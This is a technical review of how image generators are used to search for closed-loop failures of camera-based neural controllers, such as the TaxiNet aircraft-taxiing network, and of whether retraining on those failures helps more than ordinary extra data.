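# Retraining camera-based controllers on failures found with image generators

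## How an image generator is used to find controller failures

An image-based controller turns camera images into steering or motion commands, usually with a neural network. Such controllers steer taxiing aircraft in simulation, keep cars in lane and guide robot arms. They are hard to test because nobody can specify every image a camera might record. The same stretch of runway, for example, looks different at noon, at dusk and when the aircraft's own shadow lies across it. Some researchers therefore use a generator, a learned model that produces an image from the vehicle's state and an additional vector of numbers. They replace the camera with the generator and search for values of that vector that make the vehicle fail. They can then add the failures to the controller's training data. This is meant to make the controller safer in the world, but it may only make it better at handling generated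 images.

### The loop with a generator in it

A vehicle's state s is a short list of numbers that give its position and heading. At each step, the camera records an image, the network estimates the state from that image, a control law converts the estimate into a command u, and the vehicle moves to its next state. The loop is closed because each command affects the images that follow.

*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the next state as f(s, u) and the camera image as h(s, ω), where ω covers light, weather and anything else outside the vehicle. Engineers usually know f well, and for a slow aircraft they can write it in two lines. Nobody has a formula for h, so the generator g(s, z) is used in its place. The latent code z, a vector of numbers, determines everything in the generated image that the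 state does not.

At each step of a test, the generator produces the image g(s, z) from the current state s and a latent code z. The network makes an estimate from this image, the estimate is converted into a steering command, and f gives the next state, from which the process repeats. A run in which the vehicle breaks its safety requirement at any point is a closed-loop failure. The latent code that led to it, or the sequence of codes if z changes between steps, is a latent-space failure case.

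Letting the code z change at every step of a run gives a search many more ways to break a controller than keeping it fixed. Some of them involve light that changes abruptly from one second to the next, which real light seldom does. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lets z take a new value at every step in its safety analysis, although each drive that supplied the generator's training images kept one set of conditions throughout.

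### TaxiNet

Much of the research uses TaxiNet, a family of experimental networks that estimate an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera on the right wing. Boeing developed the original for a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it in the flight simulator X-Plane for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). The network outputs the cross-track error, p, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centerline, and the heading error, θ, which is the angle between the aircraft's nose and the direction of the runway.

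A simple proportional controller acts on both estimates. In the version that Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, adopted, the steering angle is

φ = −0.74 p − 0.44 θ

and the aircraft then moves according to

p ← p + v Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ

with a taxi speed v of 5 m/s, a distance L of 5 m between front and back wheels, and a time step Δt of 0.05 seconds. The controller takes a new image, and so sets a new steering angle, once a second. An aircraft 2 m off the centerline and pointing straight ahead gets a steering angle of about 1.5 degrees back toward the line. This is gentle steering, and it takes several seconds to have much effect.

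Boeing requires the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centerline at all times. For runs that start farther out, up to 8 m to either side, Fremont and colleagues instead required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and remain there. The original TaxiNet met this looser requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 9.1%. When the researchers repeated the failed runs using the true position and heading instead of the network's estimates, every run succeeded. This showed that the network, rather than the steering law, needed retraining.

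Other TaxiNet studies often require only that the aircraft stay on the runway, whose edges are 10 m from the centerline. A controller that lets the aircraft drift 5 m from the centerline meets that requirement but badly fails Boeing's, so failure rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

### Why an error on one image settles little

Under the steering equations, a single wrong estimate can have little effect. Suppose the aircraft is rolling straight along the centerline and the network misjudges its position by 5 m on one image. The wrong steering angle, 3.7 degrees, lasts for one second and turns the aircraft by about as many degrees. If every later estimate is correct, the controller turns the aircraft back before it gets more than about 0.6 m from the line. An error of only 1.6 m breaches the requirement if it recurs on every image and always to the same side, because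 the aircraft settles where its *estimated* position is zero, which is 1.6 m from the true centerline.

How dangerous a prediction error is also depends on where it happens. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, point out that the same error by a fast drone is far more dangerous beside a wall than in an empty hallway. They also found that, from certain starting positions in the morning, TaxiNet mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline, and the controller followed it off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to mislead the network, and the aircraft taxied correctly. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average to find this failure once.

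Small errors can add up to a large one if they come in the right order. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, added slight disturbances to the images seen by a small network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and capped the change to any pixel. At a cap of 4% of the brightness range, disturbances that always pushed the same way drove the aircraft off the taxiway. At 3.5% they did not, but adaptive stress testing found a sequence that turned the aircraft right and then sharply left, so that it swung across the centerline and over the edge. Random disturbances of the same size never moved it more than 5 m. A certificate that the network is robust around individual images would not have ruled out this failure, because it depends on the sequence of disturbances.

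The reason to search the whole control loop is that a search for the images with the largest estimation errors would return many whose effects the controller corrects within seconds, and would miss the modest errors that accumulate.

### Three kinds of generator

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder network that compresses an image into a latent code and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the code. In an ordinary autoencoder, a random code usually decodes to nonsense. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), the VAE avoids this by tying the codes to a simple probability distribution during training, typically a standard Gaussian. To make a new image, one draws a code from that distribution and decodes it.

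A generative adversarial network, or GAN, also has two networks, but they are trained against each other. The generator turns a random code z into an image, and the discriminator scores images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator until its images score as real. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive the state s, so the generator can serve as g(s, z) in the closed loop. GANs are hard to train, and a common fault is mode collapse, where the generator produces too little variety. One generator that Katz and colleagues built produced only views from between the painted dashes of the centerline.

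Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs and VAEs for generating realistic images and video. Training adds noise to real images and teaches a network to remove it. Generation starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, whereas a VAE decodes in one step. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook treatment, reports that diffusion models are simpler and more stable to train than GANs and that their images match or exceed GAN quality. In the common deterministic form of the sampler, the starting noise and the other inputs fully determine the output, so the noise is the latent code.

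The latent prior is the distribution from which codes are drawn during training. It is a Gaussian for VAEs and diffusion models, and often a uniform distribution over a small box for GANs. The prior is the only guide to which codes are typical and which are unlikely. A generator has had almost no training on codes that the prior rarely produces, so its images for those codes may be useless.

### Where the setting comes from

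Katz and colleagues replaced the TaxiNet camera with a GAN to try to prove the system safe. They collected 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200-meter stretch of runway, shrank each to 8 by 16 gray pixels, and trained a conditional GAN with a latent code of two numbers. They then trained a smaller network to imitate it, because verification tools could not handle the original. Joining the smaller generator to the controller gave them a single network that existing tools could analyse, with four inputs (position, heading and the two latent numbers) instead of 128 pixels. The team divided the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angles possible in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that aircraft that start on the runway with a small heading error stay on it and come close to the centerline within 16 seconds.

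The bounds were loose, and the looseness accumulates over a run. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, tightened them by treating the generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion as one function and by analysing two or three control steps at a time. On the taxiing task, the older method's final set of reachable states was 175% larger than theirs. They also added a second task, with larger images and more modern networks, in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle.

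All these proofs concern the generator's images, and Cai and colleagues state that safety on a GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world. To extend a proof to the real world, Ma and colleagues assume that for every state and every real condition, some latent code yields an image within a small distance ε of the real one. Katz and colleagues had already devised a recall metric that measures something close to this kind of coverage. Even if the assumption holds, the generator can also produce images that no camera would record. These extra images only make a proof more conservative than necessary, but they are a bigger problem for a failure search, which may return them as failures. Tests on a braking task in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) showed that a GAN's latent code widened the set of images far beyond what the camera produces.

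### Searching the latent codes

The simplest search treats the loop as a black box. It draws starting states and latent codes at random, runs the loop, and keeps the runs that end in failure. This works well when the latent code has few numbers. On the braking task, where the code has four numbers confined to a narrow range, Cai and colleagues divided the starting states into 10,000 cells, ran 5,000 random simulations from each, and found failures in 3,463 cells. Akinwande and colleagues later settled every cell by proof or counterexample, using the same generator, and found one failing cell that the random runs had missed. When runs need a lot of computation or failures are rare, Bayesian optimization or reinforcement learning can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next, still without looking inside the networks.

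Gradient search does look inside. If every part of the loop is differentiable, one can compute how a slight change in z would alter the cost of the whole run, and move z in the direction that makes the run worse. Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*, did this with the decoder of a VAE. They start from the latent code of a real training image and minimize

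−J(z′) + κ ‖z − z′‖²

where J is the control cost under the altered code z′, and κ sets the price of moving away from the original. A low κ gives harsher scenes and a high κ more ordinary ones. Since the cost is that of the control task, the search ignores changes to the image that alter the network's output but barely affect the motion.

Video generators make the search much harder. A world model predicts future camera images from past images and the robot's actions, and a driving model's starting noise can contain about a million numbers. Random sampling will probably miss a rare collision in a space that large, and every sample requires a full round of denoising. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a gradient to adjust the noise so that the generated video better matches a description such as "a collision occurs". A second model, trained on video and text, scores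 the match. On world models for driving and robot manipulation, this method raised the share of dangerous outcomes detected from 54% to 94%.

Without constraints, such a search soon drifts to noise unlike any used to train the generator. Nearly every sample from a standard Gaussian in D dimensions lies near a shell of radius √D, which is about 1,000 for a million dimensions. Penalizing improbable noise is not enough to keep the search near this shell, because the single most probable point is the zero vector. Seo and colleagues instead penalize departures from the shell, along with patterns that true noise would not contain. Katz and colleagues had the same problem on a smaller scale. Their GAN often produced flawed images near the edges of its latent box, so they cut the range of each latent number from ±1 to ±0.8.

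### Three places to test a retrained controller

The easiest way to test a retrained controller is to run it on new images from the same generator, made from latent codes that were not used in retraining. This shows whether the controller has learned more than the specific failures it was trained on. But the new images have the same systematic errors as the old ones, so the test may not distinguish a repair, which lowers the failure rate in the real world, from a patch, which lowers it only on images from that generator.

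Testing the controller in an independent simulator is stricter than testing it on generated images. X-Plane renders the runway from a three-dimensional model, so it should not reproduce the GAN's quirks. Before any retraining, Katz and colleagues ran their controller from nine starting positions on both X-Plane and generated images, and the paths were similar. However, they had trained the GAN on X-Plane images, and a test in X-Plane cannot reveal errors in how X-Plane renders light, paint or wet asphalt.

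Only real cameras can do that. Testing with them is slow, expensive and, for an aircraft near the edge of a runway, dangerous, so few studies do it, and those that do tend to use small vehicles. Ma and colleagues tested their controllers in X-Plane and the driving simulator CARLA, and then on an F1Tenth car, a small model racing car, which had to follow a lane through a physical miniature landscape.

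## How found failures are turned into training data

A search through a generator's latent codes returns images on which the controller does badly. To train a network on these images, each one must be paired with the correct output, which a newly generated image doesn't come with. Whoever retrains the controller also has to decide how many of these images to add, what to mix them with, and whether to adjust the existing network or train a new one. Agarwal and Chinchali spelled out most of these choices in 2022 and tested the result on three tasks, so their procedure is a good worked example.

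### One adversary per training image

Their controller has three parts. An encoder compresses the camera image. A small planning network takes the compressed image and the vehicle's recent positions and outputs waypoints, the positions to head for. A model-predictive controller then computes the commands that minimize J, a weighted sum of the squared distances from the waypoints and the squared control effort over the planned steps. Retraining changes the encoder and the planning network but not the model-predictive controller.

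The new images come from the gradient search through a VAE's latent codes, which minimizes

L = −J(ν̄) + κ ‖ν̄ − ν‖²

where ν is the latent code of a training image, ν̄ is the altered code, and κ is the price of moving away from the original.

An "adversary" produces the altered code. In these experiments it is only a square matrix that multiplies the code. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Pick an image at random from the original training set, together with its code and its correct waypoints.
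2. Create a new adversary for this image, with random entries in the matrix.
3. Multiply the current code by the matrix, decode the result into an image, run the controller on it, and compute J and L.
4. Change the matrix by one gradient step that lowers L.
5. Go through steps 3 and 4 K times and keep the image with the highest J.
6. Do the same for M training images, add the M new images to the original set, and retrain the two networks once.

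K was 5 to 15, depending on the task, and M was 10,000 in the two tasks with obstacles. Since each image has its own adversary, the searches can run in parallel. The controller's weights do not change until the last step, so all M images expose weaknesses of the old controller.

J is the cost of a plan made from one image, and in the taxiing task that plan has a single waypoint. The search therefore finds images that lead to high-cost plans, without simulating whether the aircraft runs off the runway. Some of these images might not cause a closed-loop failure if the aircraft went on to take more images.

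### How far to move from the original

The harsh scenes that a very low κ allows may be ones that no camera would record, while a very high κ gives images from which the controller learns little. The search settles where the gain in J from one more small move equals the extra charge for distance:

∇J = 2κ(ν̄ − ν)

If J rises at a steady rate a, the code moves a distance of a/(2κ), so doubling κ halves that distance. But J can also rise faster than the penalty, in which case the loss has no minimum and the search stops only when it runs out of steps.

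No single κ suits every task, because the size of J varies widely. In one robot-arm scene, the search raised it from 112 to 5,568. Agarwal and Chinchali used κ = 30 for the simplest task and 100 for the other two, and found that their results held over a wide range of values. When they raised κ from 0.3 to 300 on 500 scenes from the simplest task, the cost of the images found fell, as expected.

They measure distance between codes rather than pixels because two pictures of the same scene can differ in almost every pixel and still have similar codes. However, κ affects only which images the search visits, not which of them it keeps, because step 5 of the algorithm keeps the image with the highest J, whatever its distance from the original.

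In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) measured a similar trade-off on image classifiers. They pulled latent codes toward the average code, then searched for images that the classifier got wrong. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, human reviewers accepted 52% of the images found without any pull and 68% of those found when the pull cut each code's distance from the average to 0.6 of its original length. The share of starting codes that ended in a valid failure also rose, from 4.7% to 10.7%, but the images became less varied, with a standard variety score falling from 0.424 to 0.383. These figures are rough because there were only about 25 images per setting, and the researchers did not retrain the classifiers. Still, a moderate pull may be worth the lost variety, because failures that reviewers reject are of no use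 for training.

Seo and colleagues could check exactly whether the failures their search generated were possible in a toy world where they knew how a small car moved. Without the penalty that keeps the starting noise typical, the search often generated failures for action sequences that could not fail. Training on such cases would presumably make a controller needlessly cautious.

### Which label to attach

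Agarwal and Chinchali keep the original image's label if the search changes only the appearance of the scene. An aircraft 2 m to the left of the centerline is still 2 m to the left in fog, so the taxiing images keep their old positions and headings. If the search changes the scene itself, the old label may be dangerous. In the two obstacle tasks, the search moves obstacles into the robot's path, and the old waypoints may lead through them. For these images, an offline planner with full access to the positions of the obstacles and goal computes a new path. The planner can be slow because it runs only while the researchers build the dataset.

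The first rule teaches the controller a wrong position if altering the image moves the centerline. A conditional generator g(s, z) takes the aircraft's position as a separate input, so changing z should leave the aircraft where it is. This VAE has no such input, and its code also determines where the centerline runs, so an altered code can shift the line as well as dim it. Shifting the line can also raise J even if the network reads the new image correctly, because an aircraft farther from the line needs a plan with a higher control cost. Only κ counteracts this. The examples in the paper look harmless, with a centerline blurred as if by fog or a scene as dark as night.

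Some researchers avoid the problem by limiting what the generator may change. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) describes methods that use diffusion models only to replace parts of an image, such as the background, that should not affect the network's output. The original label then remains correct, but the generator cannot draw new scenes from scratch.

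Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ignore, What to React*, included the same distinction in the training loss. They used reinforcement learning in a simulator to train vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motions. They made two variants of each image. One has a different background and no distracting objects, and a loss term penalizes any difference between the actions chosen for it and for the original. The other has the target object in a different place, and a second term rewards a difference in actions, up to a cap. The model still has to learn the right action from the task reward, because neither term specifies it. Adding the two terms to the same reinforcement learning raised the average success rate under changed visual conditions by 16.6 percentage points for one model and 9.1 for another. The variants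 came from the simulator and the researchers did not search for failures, so these results are evidence only for the labelling rule.

Some generated scenes have no correct answer. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) look for ways another car could make a driving network crash. For each attack, they compute an escape path with a geometric solver that does not use the network. They discard the scene if no path stays at least 4 m clear of the attacker after a one-second reaction delay, which removed 15% of the attacks. They also compared labels on the same scripted scenes. The original network collided in 37.5% of test runs. Retraining reduced this to 34.3% with labels from a learned trajectory model, 33.1% when the label was always to brake as hard as possible, and 30.8% with the solver's escape path, only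 about two points lower than with the braking label.

A label is also worthless if the scene is physically impossible. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) starts from successful robot demonstrations, uses a world model to turn them into failures, and pairs each failure with a correction. Automatic checks of appearance and physics removed 41.9% of the generated videos before training. Agarwal and Chinchali had no such check and added every image their search kept to the training set.

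### What to mix, and what to retrain

Nobody in these studies trains on failures alone, since a network that sees only hard cases can forget the easy ones. Agarwal and Chinchali retrain on the old and new images together. They used 7,000 original and 10,000 adversarial images in their simplest task, and 20,000 original and 10,000 adversarial images in the robot-arm task. Their training function takes a dataset as input but not the old weights, which suggests that they trained the networks from scratch.

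Fine-tuning instead starts from the old weights, which takes less computation and lets the engineer freeze the parts that already work. Seyam and colleagues found that in 95.9% of one driving network's collisions, the network had detected the other car but planned badly, so they froze the perception layers and fine-tuned only the planning part. They used 50 generated scenes, each repeated eight times to make up about 13.6% of the training samples, and filled the rest with ordinary driving. Freezing the perception layers would be wrong for TaxiNet, which typically fails by misreading the image.

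Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on images from the X-Plane simulator, replacing the old training set with a new one of the same size, sampled over a wide range of conditions. The retrained network worked equally well at all times of day and under all cloud types, but it still had trouble near a runway intersection and at the start of the runway. They then trained a specialized network on images from the intersection, and it performed significantly better there.

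*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) retrained the controller from its existing weights, using the original training set plus images from states that lead the aircraft off the runway. The researchers labelled these images with the aircraft's true position and heading from the simulator. At first there were too few failure images to make a difference, so the researchers repeated them to increase their share of the training set. After one round of retraining, the set of states from which the aircraft fails was 20% smaller, but the retrained controller did worse than the old one from some states on another runway.

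### The 2022 experiment

In Agarwal and Chinchali's simplest task, a robot in a flat world seen from above must reach a goal without hitting any ellipses. In the second, a simulated robot arm must reach for a blue ball while avoiding red boxes. The third is aircraft taxiing with X-Plane images of 128 by 128 pixels, much sharper than the 8 by 16 images that others used for proofs. They ran every comparison with five random seeds, on 2,500 to 10,000 images per test set.

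They compared five ways of training:

- on the original data only
- with more data of the same or a very similar kind, such as morning images added to afternoon ones
- with standard augmentation, which changes contrast and brightness at random and blurs images
- with CURL, a method that teaches a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of the same image
- with the adversarial images

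In the taxiing task, the original controller had trained only on afternoon images. On night images, the controller retrained on adversarial images had a 36.2% lower control cost and an 89.2% lower waypoint error than the one trained with standard augmentation. In the other two tasks, the test scenes had larger obstacles than the training scenes, and control cost was 33.6% lower in the flat world and 29.1% lower for the robot arm.

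On the original test sets, the method did about as well as training on the original data alone and slightly worse than the other three baselines. The flat world results show this pattern. Each number is how many of 2,200 test scenes ended in a collision.

| Training data | Original conditions | Larger obstacles | Adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 389 | 585 | 1,058 |
| More of the same kind | 314 | 552 | 1,044 |
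| Standard augmentation | 321 | 489 | 933 |
| Adversarial images added | 334 | 422 | 623 |

The gain is largest in the last column, where the test images came from the same search and generator as the new training images. The gain is much smaller with larger obstacles.

The headline percentages may also overstate the improvement. The researchers divide the difference in flat-world collisions by their own method's count, so they report the drop from 489 to 422 as a 15.8% improvement, although collisions fell by 13.7%. If they calculated the taxiing figures the same way, the control cost at night fell by about 27% and the waypoint error by about 47%, which would still be substantial.

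### What the night result is evidence for

The paper calls its test images "real X-Plane night images", but they are real only in the sense that X-Plane rendered them rather than the VAE. The afternoon images also came from X-Plane, and the experiment contains no photographs of an actual runway at night.

A more serious problem, which Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge, is that they trained the VAE on images from all conditions, including night, because otherwise it could not have generated night scenes. The controller's original training data contained no night images, but the VAE that generated its new data had been trained on thousands, so night was not strictly a held-out condition.

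They argue that a good generator can produce infinitely many scenes, too many to train on, so a search has to pick the useful ones. A company may realistically have plenty of night footage without any record of the vehicle's exact position. It could train a generator on that footage, since this training needs no position labels, and then use the generator to turn labelled afternoon images into labelled night-like ones. The experiment supports this use, but it gives no reason to expect that a generator trained only on daylight images would help a controller at night.

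The experiment also doesn't establish that the search was necessary. None of the baselines had access to night images in any form, so the method had two advantages over them: a search guided by control cost and a generator trained on night scenes. Retraining with images decoded from random codes in the same VAE, added with the same labels, could separate the two, but the experiment has no such baseline. A plot of the latent codes shows the adversarial images close to the night images and the augmented ones far away, but images from random codes might also be close to the night images.

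The two obstacle tasks are less open to this problem, because the researchers say only the taxiing VAE trained on the changed conditions. But their test is easier in one respect, because the new training data resemble the test scenes by design. The search moves obstacles into the robot's way, and the test scenes have larger obstacles that are more often in the way.

### Methods since 2022

Researchers have continued to retrain models on images from latent searches in simpler settings. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2025) blends the latent code of one image with that of an image from another class until a classifier makes a mistake. Retraining on the resulting images can improve the classifier's accuracy, but a classifier has no control loop, so this cannot show whether a vehicle would drive better.

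The closest successor for controllers is Ma and colleagues' training method, which searches over the vehicle's states instead of latent codes. Their GAN generates the images, and a verification tool computes bounds on where the vehicle can go from a given state, whatever the latent code. The training loss penalizes wide bounds. States with the worst bounds go into a queue, and each training batch mixes states from the queue with random ones. The queue changes as the controller improves, whereas Agarwal and Chinchali's images all target the controller as it was before retraining.

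The labels come from an "anchor", an earlier controller that already works reasonably well, and a second loss term keeps the new controller's outputs close to the anchor's. But the anchor takes the same generated images as input, so when it gets one wrong, its output is a bad target and only the safety term can correct the error. The bounds also require small networks and images. The generator produces 8-by-16-pixel grayscale images from a code of ten numbers.

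Modern video generators are far too slow for either approach. Seyam and colleagues need about 1.4 GPU-hours to render one 5.4-second scene from six cameras, and one attack takes around sixty attempts. Rendering every attempt for 50 scenes would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours, so they leave images out of the search. They copy the planning part of the driving network and put a small adapter in front of it that reads the positions of cars and lanes directly. They then use gradients to adjust the steering and acceleration of an attacking car. This takes about 30 GPU-hours, and rendering the 50 finished scenes takes another 70.

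The scenes lose some of their effect when rendered as images. The first of the two original driving networks crashed into the attacker in 32 of its 50 rendered scenes, and the second in 26. Fine-tuning each network on all 50 of its scenes still cut the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for the first and from 37.5% to 19.2% for the second. The test simulator reconstructs recorded drives and does not use the generator that rendered the training scenes, so the improvement cannot come merely from the networks getting used to that generator's images.

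*Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) uses no images. A diffusion model generates dangerous traffic, and the driving policy, which takes a map of lanes as input, trains on the results. On the scenarios the researchers used for tuning, failures fell by 100% in one setting and 43% in another. On a separate set, failures fell by 30% to 37.5%, but the policy drove much more gently there, so it may have partly learned to be careful everywhere.

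## Whether failure cases help more than ordinary extra data

Most networks improve when they get more training images of any kind, and many improve if they train for longer. So if a controller fails less often after retraining on 1,000 failure images, the improvement may have little to do with the images being failures. Testing this requires comparing that controller with a second one trained on the same schedule with 1,000 extra images from the same source, chosen without regard to failure. Agarwal and Chinchali's taxiing experiment has a baseline with extra ordinary images, but those came from X-Plane and the adversarial images came from a VAE, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using failures.

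Conventional simulators allow a cleaner comparison because a learned generator's errors cannot affect the result. X-Plane renders both failure images and ordinary images from the same 3D model and supplies the correct label for each.

Comparing equal numbers of failure images and ordinary images is fair if training is the bottleneck, but it ignores the time spent finding the failures. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) needed an average of 30 seconds to find one image that a car detector got wrong with random sampling, and 92 seconds with evenly spaced samples. They could presumably have rendered many ordinary images in that time. *F4R* (2026), which describes a method for retraining robots on their failures, matches preparation time instead, comparing one hour of human demonstrations on a real robot with 50 minutes of preparation and 10 minutes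 of simulated runs.

### TaxiNet retrained in X-Plane

Boeing gave Fremont and colleagues the original TaxiNet without telling them which images it had been trained on, so they had to find the gaps by testing. They varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, the time of day, the clouds and the rain, and simulated 30 seconds of taxiing each time.

TaxiNet's failures clustered at particular times and places. It did badly in the early morning, and it veered off the runway about 1,450 m along, where another runway crosses and obscures the centerline and edge markings. It was also erratic on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the image after noon. When they turned off shadows in X-Plane, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared.

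They then trained three new networks, each with the same number of images and training settings as the original. For the first, they sampled the whole range of conditions at random. For the second, they covered the same range with a Halton sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random sampling. For the third, they took more images from the two stretches of runway where the retrained networks still did worst.

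| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Varied, random sampling | 82% | 3.9% |
| Varied, even sampling | 83% | 0.6% |
| More images from the two worst stretches | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from a varied training set that targeted no particular failure. It raised the success rate by 27 points, and emphasizing the worst stretches added another three or four points. Sampling evenly barely changed the success rate but cut runway exits by more than 80%, and targeting failures hardly reduced them further.

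The third network's gain also came with worse performance on part of the runway. Half of its images came from the 400 m around the intersection and 35% from the first 400 m of the runway. The remaining 1,200 m, 60% of the runway, supplied only 15%, and there the network did worse than both networks trained on varied sets. Near the intersection it rarely left the runway, but it still typically strayed several meters from the centerline.

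If each network had about 4,000 test runs, the difference between 83% and 86% is larger than the random choice of runs would be expected to produce. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because Fremont and colleagues report only one training run per set. In *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three copies of a simulated robot policy that differed only in random seed succeeded in 86%, 82% and 78% of the same tests. That was a different kind of network, but the spread is a reason to treat a three-point difference between single training runs as weak evidence.

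### Adding 20% more images

In an appendix, Fremont and colleagues ran the control described above. They started from the network that met the requirement in 82% of runs, enlarged its training set by 20%, and trained it for 20 more passes through the data. They did this three times, each with a different kind of extra image.

| Extra images | Met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (starting network) | 82% |
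| Ordinary images from the full range of conditions | 85% |
| Images from a learned distribution of failures | 82% |
| Images from the runway intersection | 73% |

The learned distribution came from cross-entropy sampling, which repeatedly draws test conditions and shifts toward those where the network does badly. After about 1,200 runs, 95% of its samples started between 1,200 and 1,600 m along the runway, where the network did worst. Training on images from this distribution did not raise the success rate, while training on the same number of ordinary images raised it by three points. Without this comparison, one might have concluded that further training had stopped helping.

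The 73% result is harder to explain. The extra images raised the intersection's share of the training set from 10% to 25%, which is two and a half times its share of the runway. The 86% network's training set overrepresented the area around the intersection by the same factor. The 73% network also kept all its old images from the rest of the runway, whereas the 86% network had only a quarter of the usual number there. So neither too many intersection images nor too few ordinary ones can fully explain the result.

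The two networks also differed in other ways. One continued from existing weights, while the other was apparently trained from scratch. One got its extra images from a strip of only 200 m, where the markings are hard to see, while the other got them from two stretches of 400 m. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and the low figure might also be due to chance in a single training run. Fremont and colleagues concluded that they could do no better by adding to the old set than by generating a larger one from scratch.

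### Failures found by reachability analysis

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* gets its failure images by computing every state from which the controller will take the aircraft off the runway. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the runway's edge, counted as negative once the aircraft is off. For an aircraft that starts in state x, the value

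V(x) = min l(x(τ)), for τ from 0 to T

is the smallest such distance over the next T seconds, here 10. The unsafe set contains all states where V(x) is zero or less.

Reachability analysis finds this set by working backward. A state is unsafe if the controller's command there leads to a state already known to be unsafe, so one image per state is enough. Simulating a run from every state would also find the set, but each run needs a new image at every step. The researchers rendered images at about a million states and trained a neural network to approximate V. This took about 15 hours, and they estimate that simulating a run from each state would have taken 70 days.

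The failure images came from the unsafe set of one runway, at Grant County International Airport, in the morning and at night under clear skies. Retraining shrank the unsafe set by 20%. It also lowered the network's prediction error by 10% over 125 random trajectories on a runway at Atlanta that had supplied no failure images. At Atlanta, however, the old controller still did better from some starting states. Some of the retrained controller's failures there involved features missing from its failure images, such as another runway merging from the right.

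The study did not retrain a network on the same number of ordinary images for comparison. The retrained network had more data and more training than the old one, and either could account for some of the 20%. The lower error at Atlanta is encouraging because it was measured on random trajectories rather than on failures, but extra ordinary images might have lowered it too.

However, the 20% may understate how much the network improved. The unsafe set includes states where the aircraft is so close to the edge and pointing outward that this gentle steering cannot save it even with perfect estimates, so retraining the network cannot remove those states. Images from them may also teach the network little, since its estimates for them may already be correct. For comparison, leaving TaxiNet unchanged and adding a detector that slowed the aircraft whenever an image looked dangerous shrank the unsafe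 set by 42%.

### Forgetting and its remedies

A network stores what it knows about ordinary and unusual images in the same weights. If training continues on unusual images alone, nothing in the loss penalizes a change that spoils the ordinary ones, and the network can lose abilities it had before. This is called catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is to keep the old images in the training set, which changes the problem to one of proportions. With N old images and n failure images, each repeated k times, the failures' share of the training set is

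α = kn / (N + kn)

If 500 failures are added to 10,000 old images, they make up less than 5% of the set and have little effect on the average loss. Repeating each failure ten times raises their share to a third, which is why the researchers in the reachability study repeated theirs. Repeating an image k times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it k times the weight. It adds no information, so a network that sees the same 500 images repeatedly may memorize them without learning what they have in common.

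Keeping the old images does not fully prevent harm, because failure images are a biased sample. In the reachability study, many show an aircraft near an edge and pointing toward it, since that is how an aircraft leaves a runway. A network could lower its loss on these images by assuming that an aircraft near an edge always points outward, and it would then misjudge one that is already steering back to the center. Nobody has checked whether this happened to TaxiNet, but the risk exists whenever a search returns failures that resemble one another and have similar labels.

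How much harm is acceptable depends on how common the failure region is. Suppose a share p of all runs start there, retraining raises the success rate by a in that region, and it lowers the rate by b everywhere else. The overall success rate rises only if

p a > (1 − p) b

The strip around the intersection covers a tenth of the runway, so retraining raises the overall success rate only if the loss elsewhere is less than a ninth of the gain in the strip. Even if every run in the strip went from failure to success, a loss of just over 11 percentage points elsewhere would cancel the gain. The network whose overall success rate fell from 82% to 73% must have lost at least 10 points on the rest of the runway, unless it also got worse at the intersection.

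Researchers mix failure cases with other data in widely varying proportions. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) fine-tuned a robot policy at a reduced learning rate on batches of 80% old data and 20% new data from difficult conditions, and its performance in ordinary conditions improved. In *RoboCoEvo*, Qi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) mix old demonstrations and failure data in equal parts. Ankile and colleagues normally limit repeats of observed failures to half of each round of data collection on real robots. They use the rest for starting positions as far as possible from those already used, which also helps to uncover new failures.

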